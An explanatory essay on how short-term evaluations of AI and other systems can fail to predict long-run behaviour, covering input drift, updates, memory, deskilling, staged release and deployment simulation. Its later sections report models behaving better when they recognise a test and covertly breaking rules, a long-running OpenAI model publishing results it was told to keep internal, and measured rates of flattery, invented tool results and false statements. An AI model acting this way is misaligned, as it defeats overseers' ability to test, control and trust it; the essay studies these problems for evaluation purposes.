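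Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. They also used the results to predict the long-term effects of later changes, but they had few cases to learn from because each long study usually took about three months. Their models worked for changes in advertisement quality but were much less useful for changes in page design.

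### How often the direction changes

The experts in the Sigerson report largely agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change to an online service usually have the same sign. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. In 2012, researchers at Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become a significant effect in the opposite direction. Google's advertisements seem to be an exception to this pattern.

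The Netflix figure is encouraging but easy to overrate. If Netflix would reject 90% of changes at the later date, rejecting every change would match the later decision 90% of the time. Two months is also short compared with the years a company hopes to keep a customer. Several companies run 10,000 tests a year, and at that volume a 5% disagreement rate would mean 500 early decisions a year that differ from the later ones.

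Known reversals, where the early and later effects go in opposite directions, are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality, pricing, and attempts to get online game players to spend more. When Facebook weakened its clickbait filters for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people fewer and more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. In both cases, a short test would have favoured the version that led to less activity in the long run.

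The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. Pinterest found that a type of notification raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch but by only 2.5% in the long run. Other effects grow over time. On social media, a change in how a site ranks posts can take about a month to reach half its final effect. If the effect follows an exponential curve like Google's, only about 15% of it will be visible after a week (1 − 2^(−7/30)).

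Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on when an early outcome can stand in for a later one. Companies rarely run long experiments, and they tend to stop those with very large early effects, so the ones that last are not a representative sample.

### More code, slightly more software

AI coding tools produce a series of outcomes, from lines of code within minutes to programs that people use months later. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures several of these outcomes using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

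Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, so a comparison with less active people would have exaggerated the tool's effect. By going back a year, they also avoided comparing AI users with people who were using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

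| Weekly output | Increase from autocomplete | Increase from agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 10% | 20% |

Autonomous agents add further commits. With all three kinds of tool, commits increase by about 180% in total, but releases increase by only 30%.

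A comparison group is essential because developers were already releasing software more often before AI coding tools existed. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new software packages from 2014 had about six releases in their first year, and those from 2019 had ten. To check their method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which helps developers package software and may make them more productive, raised commits by 23%. Some of the effect they attribute to AI could therefore come from developers adopting tools when they are busy, but probably not most of it.

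The figure for releases is the least certain. It was 29% for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and close to zero for users of the other two agent tools. It covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool, which for Claude Code was 2,800 of roughly 17,300 users. If they were unusually active, comparing their releases with all developers' commits could be misleading, because AI raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers and 217% among the least active. Demirer and colleagues did find that gains were smaller for releases than for code at different levels of activity.

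They then looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions also rose sharply. But new iPhone apps, Android apps and Chrome extensions attracted no more use in total during their first three months than earlier ones had. They used ratings as a proxy for use of iPhone apps, and downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions.

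Demirer and colleagues favor the explanation that releases rose only slightly because people still have to review, combine and test the code. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. With the fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if human effort stayed the same. The model fits the autocomplete results well, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match.

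AI might also write longer code, which could account for some of the rise in lines. It might split the same work into more commits, but lines per commit didn't fall, so smaller commits are unlikely to explain the rest.

Use may also have failed to grow because the new apps are worse, or because people have no more time to look for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations with their data. They think they can rule out that the new apps serve small audiences better, because the share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. This conclusion is too strong, because the share with at least ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps rose by more than half, more apps than before reached at least ten ratings.

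The later outcome may need more time to appear. The data cover barely a year of widespread use of coding agents, and an app may need several rounds of improvement before it becomes popular. If that is the explanation, rather than the apps being worse, apps from 2025 should gain users in later years faster than older apps did at the same age, but it is too early to make that comparison.

Commits are a poor surrogate for useful software when evaluators want to know what AI has achieved. Before AI tools existed, a developer who doubled their commits might have released much more software. AI changes the relation between the two, so a forecast of releases based on old records would be too high. This violates Prentice's condition, because predicting a developer's releases from their commits now also requires knowing whether they used AI.

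### When a short study is enough

A short study can justify a long-run claim if its early measures cover every important way the system could affect the later outcome. Judging whether they do takes knowledge of how the system works, because a correlation in old records can't reveal a new way for the system to fail. The requirement is simpler if the study measures the final outcome itself for a shorter time. Prentice noted that deaths in a trial's first two years can stand in for deaths overall if the treatment doesn't affect death rates after that. An effect that is still growing or shrinking when the study ends is a sign that this condition may not hold.

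A record of similar cases followed to the end is also strong evidence, but the cases have to be closely related. A surrogate that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to how a site ranks posts. The surrogate can also stop working when people aim for it. One expert in the Sigerson report gave the example of a company that knows people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day seven, but that may no longer mean they will stay. The study also has to include the right people, and short online tests tend to miss those who visit rarely.

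A claim about long-run performance should be no more precise than the evidence for it. A two-week test may be enough to choose the better of two versions if the results of similar past tests rarely changed direction, but it may be a poor guide to how much better that version will be in a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" when checking whether short experiments can be trusted, so somebody still has to run a few long ones.

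The owner can't yet meet these conditions for the audit, because an entry can match the answer key and still rest on a misread contract. After the first month, an accountant could check a sample of the agent's entries against the contracts to look for such misreadings. The owner could also give the agent last year's invoices, without the finished books, and compare its ledger with the accounts the auditor approved. That would take days rather than a year because the audit has already happened, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes about contracts or tax rules that are new this year.

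## How the system in use comes to differ from the one tested

The fifth premise of the inference is that the system in use remains the one the owner tested. The system here includes the software, the invoices that arrive and the people who work with the agent, because results depend on all three. Any of these can change after the test. The agent may also have behaved differently during the test because it recognised that it was being tested.

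As a precaution, the owner could repeat the test every few months, using either the original 200 invoices or 200 new ones. The original invoices can show whether the agent has changed, but only new ones can show how it copes with changes in the work.

### Inputs that change

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on this, because they record what a model predicted and what later happened to the patient. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months of use, during which nobody changed the models or their alert settings. The ranking score below, on which guessing scores 0.5, is the one researchers used to judge Epic's sepsis model.

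| What the system predicts | Ranking score before release | First six months | After six months | Calibration slope before release | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

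The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual ones. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. At 0.71, if the model predicts that one patient's odds of deterioration are ten times another's, the actual odds differ by a factor of only about five.

The ranking scores fell by 0.02 to 0.07, and the smallest drop could be due to chance. Calibration got worse in all four systems. In the ward and sepsis systems, it had already fallen below 0.9 in the first six months, when the ranking scores had barely moved, so a hospital that watched only the ranking score would have noticed the problem late.

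Poor calibration was associated with missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory results that weren't back when the model ran, and much less with changes in the patients' age, sex and other characteristics. These are correlations from a single organisation, and Kopanitsa doesn't identify the systems, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to predict which of its more than five million primary-care patients will die or go into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original formula to patient records from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% died or went into hospital within 90 days at the start of the period, compared with 14.3% at the end. That corresponds to about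 18,000 more false alarms. But they found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and much of the later decline coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic.

However, the outcome itself became rarer, falling from 3.76% of all patients to 2.97%. The model flags a tenth of patients whatever happens, so the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is

(share of cases caught × share of patients who have the outcome) / 0.1.

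The model caught about 48% of cases in both years. With that figure, the formula gives 18.0% for the first year and 14.3% for the last, very close to the actual figures. In both years, flagged patients were nearly five times as likely as the average patient to have the outcome. So the model picked out high-risk patients about as well as before, and nearly all the decline came from the change in how many people died or went into hospital. A nurse who phones everyone on the list would still make more unnecessary calls.

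Whether a model has declined can therefore depend on what people use it for. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 on records from the next six years. The model's ranking score rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4. It remained reliable for a doctor comparing patients but became less reliable for a manager planning staffing.

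Some models still perform well on data collected years later. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong hospitals, researchers trained models on different years and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852 for predicting deaths and the one trained on 2017 data scored 0.878, so using data nine years older lowered the score by less than 0.03. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader survey by Vela and colleagues, who found some decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. The pathology paper warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will get worse, and describes decline as a risk rather than a certainty. The 91% figure also doesn't measure how large the declines were.

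Repeating the original test wouldn't detect any of this, because an unchanged model given the same cases will score the same as before, apart from any randomness in its answers. New cases would reveal the change, but only once somebody knows their outcomes, which took between a day and eight weeks for Kopanitsa's systems. Missing inputs are visible immediately. The owner could similarly count the invoices each week that have a field the agent can't read, without waiting for anyone to check the entries.

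### Updates, memory and learning

The software can also change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its pre-release tests and a trial with a small group of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery.

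An owner who knows about an update can rerun the original 200 invoices with little work, because the answer key already exists. This would detect a large drop in accuracy, but probably not a small one. A fall from 95% to 92% would add about six failures in 200, which could easily be chance, but the same fall would add nearly 1,100 failures over a year. As with GPT-4o, the test also can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure, such as how politely the agent writes to suppliers.

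So far, most changes of this kind have come in separate steps, as new versions replaced old ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the changes became continuous. It focuses on a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

1. Developers now train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it.
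2. The model that people use therefore has the same weights as the one evaluators tested, until the next update.
3. A model that learned from its users would keep changing its weights after release.
4. After enough learning, the evaluation would describe a model that no longer exists.

The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Security professionals sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. Training it to refuse harmful requests changes the same weights as the rest of its training, so new learning could overwrite what it learned about refusing.

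Testing the assistant constantly might not solve the problem. If it also learns from the tests, it may get better at passing them without getting any safer. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and evaluating it again whenever it exceeds those limits. It also wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise isn't yet true of the leading models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself says that these models don't yet learn continually on a large scale and may not for some time. Its scenarios are thought experiments, so they can't show how quickly a test result would go out of date. A coding assistant might learn about thousands of new software libraries without becoming any more willing to write malware, so an earlier test of that willingness could still be accurate.

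The Initiative sets aside stored memory because a model that looks up old conversations or documents keeps the same weights. That distinction matters for repairs, since deleting a bad document is easier than removing a bad habit from the weights. But errors in stored memory can still harm the owner. Suppose the agent keeps notes on each supplier and wrongly records in April that one supplier's bills are exempt from tax. It will then get every later bill from that supplier wrong, even though its weights haven't changed since the test.

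If the owner repeats the test on a fresh copy of the agent, the copy will have no notes and the error won't appear. To reproduce the error, the owner has to test a copy that has the notes, using invoices from the suppliers the notes concern. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

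People also respond to a system, and their responses can change its results. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to take another route, leaving the road clear.

Suppose a hospital model predicts the risk that a certain group of patients will deteriorate. Without extra care, 40% of them would. Nurses give more attention to patients with higher predictions, so that if the model predicts a risk of p, the actual risk becomes

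f(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p.

Before release, nobody sees the predictions, and the model correctly predicts that 40% of the patients will deteriorate. After release, the nurses see this figure and give extra care, so only 20% deteriorate. The model now looks badly wrong, although it is having the effect the hospital wanted.

If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 20%. The nurses will then give less extra care, and the actual risk will rise to 30%. With further retraining, the predictions will go to 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%, where they match the actual risk. But patients will be worse off than when the model predicted 40%, because their actual risk was then only 20%.

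Retraining may also never settle. If the nurses give extra care only when the predicted risk is at least 30%, and that care halves a patient's risk from 40% to 20%, no prediction can be accurate. Any prediction of 30% or more leads to an actual risk of 20%, and any lower prediction leads to 40%, so retraining can keep switching the prediction between the two.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation of this problem using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. The researchers found that using such models may worsen their own later performance and that of other models, because the models change the care recorded in later data. The size of the simulated effect depends on how the researchers assumed staff would respond.

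The same process might explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's study. Ward staff saw the deterioration scores, and the system predicted transfers to intensive care, which good early treatment can prevent.

A repeat test on new patients would show that predictions and outcomes no longer matched, but not why. To find out whether the model had become less accurate or the staff had prevented the outcome, the hospital would need to compare these patients with similar ones whose predictions nobody saw. Withholding useful warnings for this purpose may be unethical.

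The owner's suppliers could respond to the agent too. A dishonest supplier who discovers that the agent pays any bill under $500 without a query may split a $2,000 bill into five. The invoices in the original test couldn't show this, because the suppliers sent them before the agent was in use.

### Doctors after working with AI

People may also get worse at doing or checking a task once a system does it for them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the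 screen.

The tool was switched on for some days and off for others as part of a larger trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the tool arrived and three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% in the 795 examinations before the tool arrived to 22.4% in the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

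Doctors who work with the tool might come to search less thoroughly on their own. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking the screen. They may have been waiting for its markings instead of scanning the whole image, and that habit could persist when they work without it.

The drop may have other causes. Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI or without it, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

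Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because busier doctors might miss more whether or not they had ever used AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 if examinations with AI are counted.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods. But these are rare enough that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction.

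Letters to the journal questioned what the result means. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may put less effort into a task the tool does reliably and more into other parts of the examination. They regarded this as dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the tool fails. In reply, the study team described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

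The reply also raises a problem for the evidence in favour of AI. Twenty randomised trials had found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points on average. If doctors in those trials had already become six points worse at working alone, their results without AI would have been too low, and the benefit over doctors who had never used AI would be only about two points. This is speculative, because nobody knows whether the doctors in those trials had lost any skill, but it shows how a change in people can distort the test.

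The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It covered 13 Norwegian endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

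| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish study's estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, includes smaller losses that would fit both studies.

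The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is gone. The Norwegian doctors were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a small loss. The case for lasting harm is therefore weak, but a temporary loss would still matter to a hospital that uses the tool most days and needs its doctors to manage when it breaks down.

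Evaluators could not detect this by testing the AI tool on stored images, however often they repeated the test. They would have to test the people who use it. van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking doctors' performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work without it. Similarly, the bookkeeper the owner relies on to catch the agent's mistakes may check less carefully after months of correct payments. The owner could add a few deliberate errors to the payments the bookkeeper reviews and count how many she catches in the first month and the sixth.

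### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is being tested. It may cause a system to behave differently after release even if the system itself has not changed. Test questions often look artificial, and a model trained on a lot of writing about AI may have seen many like them.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the same kind of ranking measure used for the hospital models, while people scored 0.92. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and may not act differently if it does.

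Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they think they are being tested. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained a model called o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

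Anthropic found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same year. According to its system card, Anthropic's report on testing the model, it recognised many alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. These results come from 2025 models, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

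The effect on a test result depends on how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of tasks it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of test tasks, evaluators will observe a rate of

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%.

If the agent believes every real task is real, the rate in use will be 1%, more than three times the rate in testing. Running a million test tasks instead of a thousand would give evaluators a more precise estimate of the test rate, but not of the rate in use.

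If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test can't reveal the difference, because the model can recognise the test again. New test cases help only if the model can't distinguish them from real work, which is one reason to test models on replayed real conversations. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise one without writing this down. The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. This problem may matter less for an accounting agent than for a model being tested for deception, since an agent that misreads a handwritten bill in real work will probably misread it in a test too.

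### Failures that appeared in use

A model can also behave differently after release because real use gives it longer to act, even if it never recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the model sometimes took actions they had not allowed. In one case, it published results openly after being told to share them only inside the company.

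OpenAI reports that its existing tests missed these failures. It attributes the failures mainly to the model's persistence, because earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle, while this one often kept trying. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Tests designed for models that give up quickly may end before such behaviour appears. But OpenAI doesn't describe the earlier tests in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they were too short or lacked the situations that produce these failures.

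Repeating those tests would probably have produced the same reassuring results. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This supports basing tests on real failures, though OpenAI gives no figures. The new tests can detect the same failures if they recur, but may miss new kinds of failure.

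OpenAI then restored limited access with closer monitoring. It observed no serious attempts to get round the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the report. That is encouraging, but it is another short record without a serious failure. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the model did in that time, so nobody outside the company can work out what failure rate the record rules out.

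## How evaluators extend and limit their claims

When a short evaluation doesn't support a claim about long-run performance, AI developers can look for better evidence or make a narrower claim. Some now test new models on real conversations before release, widen access in stages and monitor the models afterwards. Some researchers also want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, so that outsiders can judge how far the results extend.

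### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, evaluators test a new model on replayed real conversations or tasks to predict how it will behave after release. Because the test cases come from actual use, they don't have to guess what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
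2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of bad behaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

They tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives five of their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2 in March 2026. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses.

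| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning suggests is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so if a behaviour occurs ten times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. The worst forecast, too low by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something.

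OpenAI's usual tests include prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, these prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of 13 cases, and deployment simulation did so in 12. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremist content, on which every model scored zero, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven of ten, a much smaller lead.

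A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer than this method in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed, and nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change.

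Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not significantly beat either rival method. They improved their method after the release but before looking at the results. The revised forecasts did better than the adversarial prompts, but the team had to correct an error in that comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

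To find out where the errors came from, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, and much less from changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will want.

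Replaying conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases from traditional evaluations.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of one million. Old conversations may also lack whatever would trigger a new model's worst behaviour, such as a tool that its predecessor didn't have.

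### Simulated tools and public conversations

Replaying a task is harder when the model uses tools, because the result of each call depends on the state of another system when the call is made. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the evaluators want to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on roughly 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and measured realism by asking a model to pick the real run from a pair. The model wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network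 services.

This shows that one model couldn't tell the runs apart, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulated runs contain the right number of failures. As a further check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, and the rates of bad behaviour were close to the real ones. The original run is a less useful guide when a new model takes a very different route, which is when a forecast would matter most.

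Outside auditors can't see a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute. WildChat is a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to spot large problems, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between similar models.

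A company with few records can test its system on simulated users instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, with simulated responses from the bank's systems. The bank screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then gave the chosen model to real customers in a randomised test. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points.

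Alcobaça and colleagues, some of whom work for the simulator's maker, use the simulator to decide which agents deserve a live test, and don't claim that it predicts the bank's actual figures. This is a sensible use, but the bank never tried the rejected agents on customers, so nobody knows how many of them were good. The simulation also bypasses the bank's real software, so it can't reveal faults there.

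Before accepting an update, the owner of the invoice agent could similarly replay last month's invoices in a copy of the accounts and compare the new entries with the corrected ledger.

### Releasing a system in stages

Some evidence comes only from use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which developers can't be confident that a driverless car is safe until many are on the road, but can't justify putting them there without that confidence. Staged release partly solves this. The developer starts with limited use, and each stage without a failure supports a somewhat larger one. Waymo's taxi service grew city by city in this way. It was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

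*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this practice "confidence bootstrapping" and argue that it is inevitable, because any claim of very high safety has a real chance of being wrong. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum probability that the next period will pass without a failure, and bases the size of each stage on that probability.

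The simpler 3/n rule is enough to show how the stages grow. Suppose the owner lets the agent make payments in batches, and a check after each batch reveals any serious error. After n clean tasks, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is about 3/n. The owner is willing to risk an average of one serious error per batch if the true rate is at that limit. The next batch can then contain m tasks, where

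m × 3/n = 1, so m = n/3.

| Batch | Clean tasks before it | Upper limit on serious errors | Tasks in the batch | Time at 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 1.5% | 66 | Under a day |
| 5th | 629 | 0.48% | 209 | 2 days |
| 10th | 2,646 | 0.11% | 882 | 9 days |
| 15th | 11,149 | 0.03% | 3,716 | 37 days |
| 18th | 26,426 | 0.01% | 8,808 | 88 days |

If nothing goes wrong, the year ends during the nineteenth batch. If the agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks, it would make about 1.2 such errors on average before a check stopped it, compared with 36 or 37 in a year that nobody checked until the end. The batches limit the damage an unreliable agent can do before somebody notices, but they don't make the agent more reliable.

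The calculation depends on each stage resembling the ones before it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much a clean record in one city supports a safety claim about another. In one case, a car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, and its assessors are 80% confident that it is at least as safe in the second. They still need another 69 million miles in the second city to claim with 95% confidence that the car is 100 times safer there than a human driver. Their 80% confidence leaves a 20% chance that the first city's record doesn't carry over, which is too much for a claim at 95%. A major update to the invoice agent would raise the same problem, and a cautious owner would go back to small batches.

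Stages also have to last long enough for failures to show. If an error comes to light only at the December audit, eighteen clean batches before then are not evidence that it is absent.

### Watching a system after release

Drug regulators don't assume that trials will find every side effect. Weidinger and colleagues describe how health providers, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms to shared databases after a product goes on sale. One US database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities responded with a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports can improve later tests too. A database of faults in medical devices showed failures linked to patients' race, which led to guidance on whom manufacturers should include in studies before release.

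Active monitoring by US regulators contributed to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires by the early 1980s. For testing before use, Weidinger and colleagues give the example of aviation, where engineers test a design in simulation before anyone flies it. They argue that generative AI needs evidence from both before and after release, partly because people use it for purposes its developers never planned.

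A report of harm shows that a failure is possible, but working out how often it happens also requires knowing how many times the system was used. Three complaints about wrong payments would be alarming after 300 payments and much less so after 300,000. Complaints also miss errors that nobody notices, and an overpaid supplier has little reason to complain. The owner therefore learns more from checking a random sample of entries than from waiting for suppliers to call.

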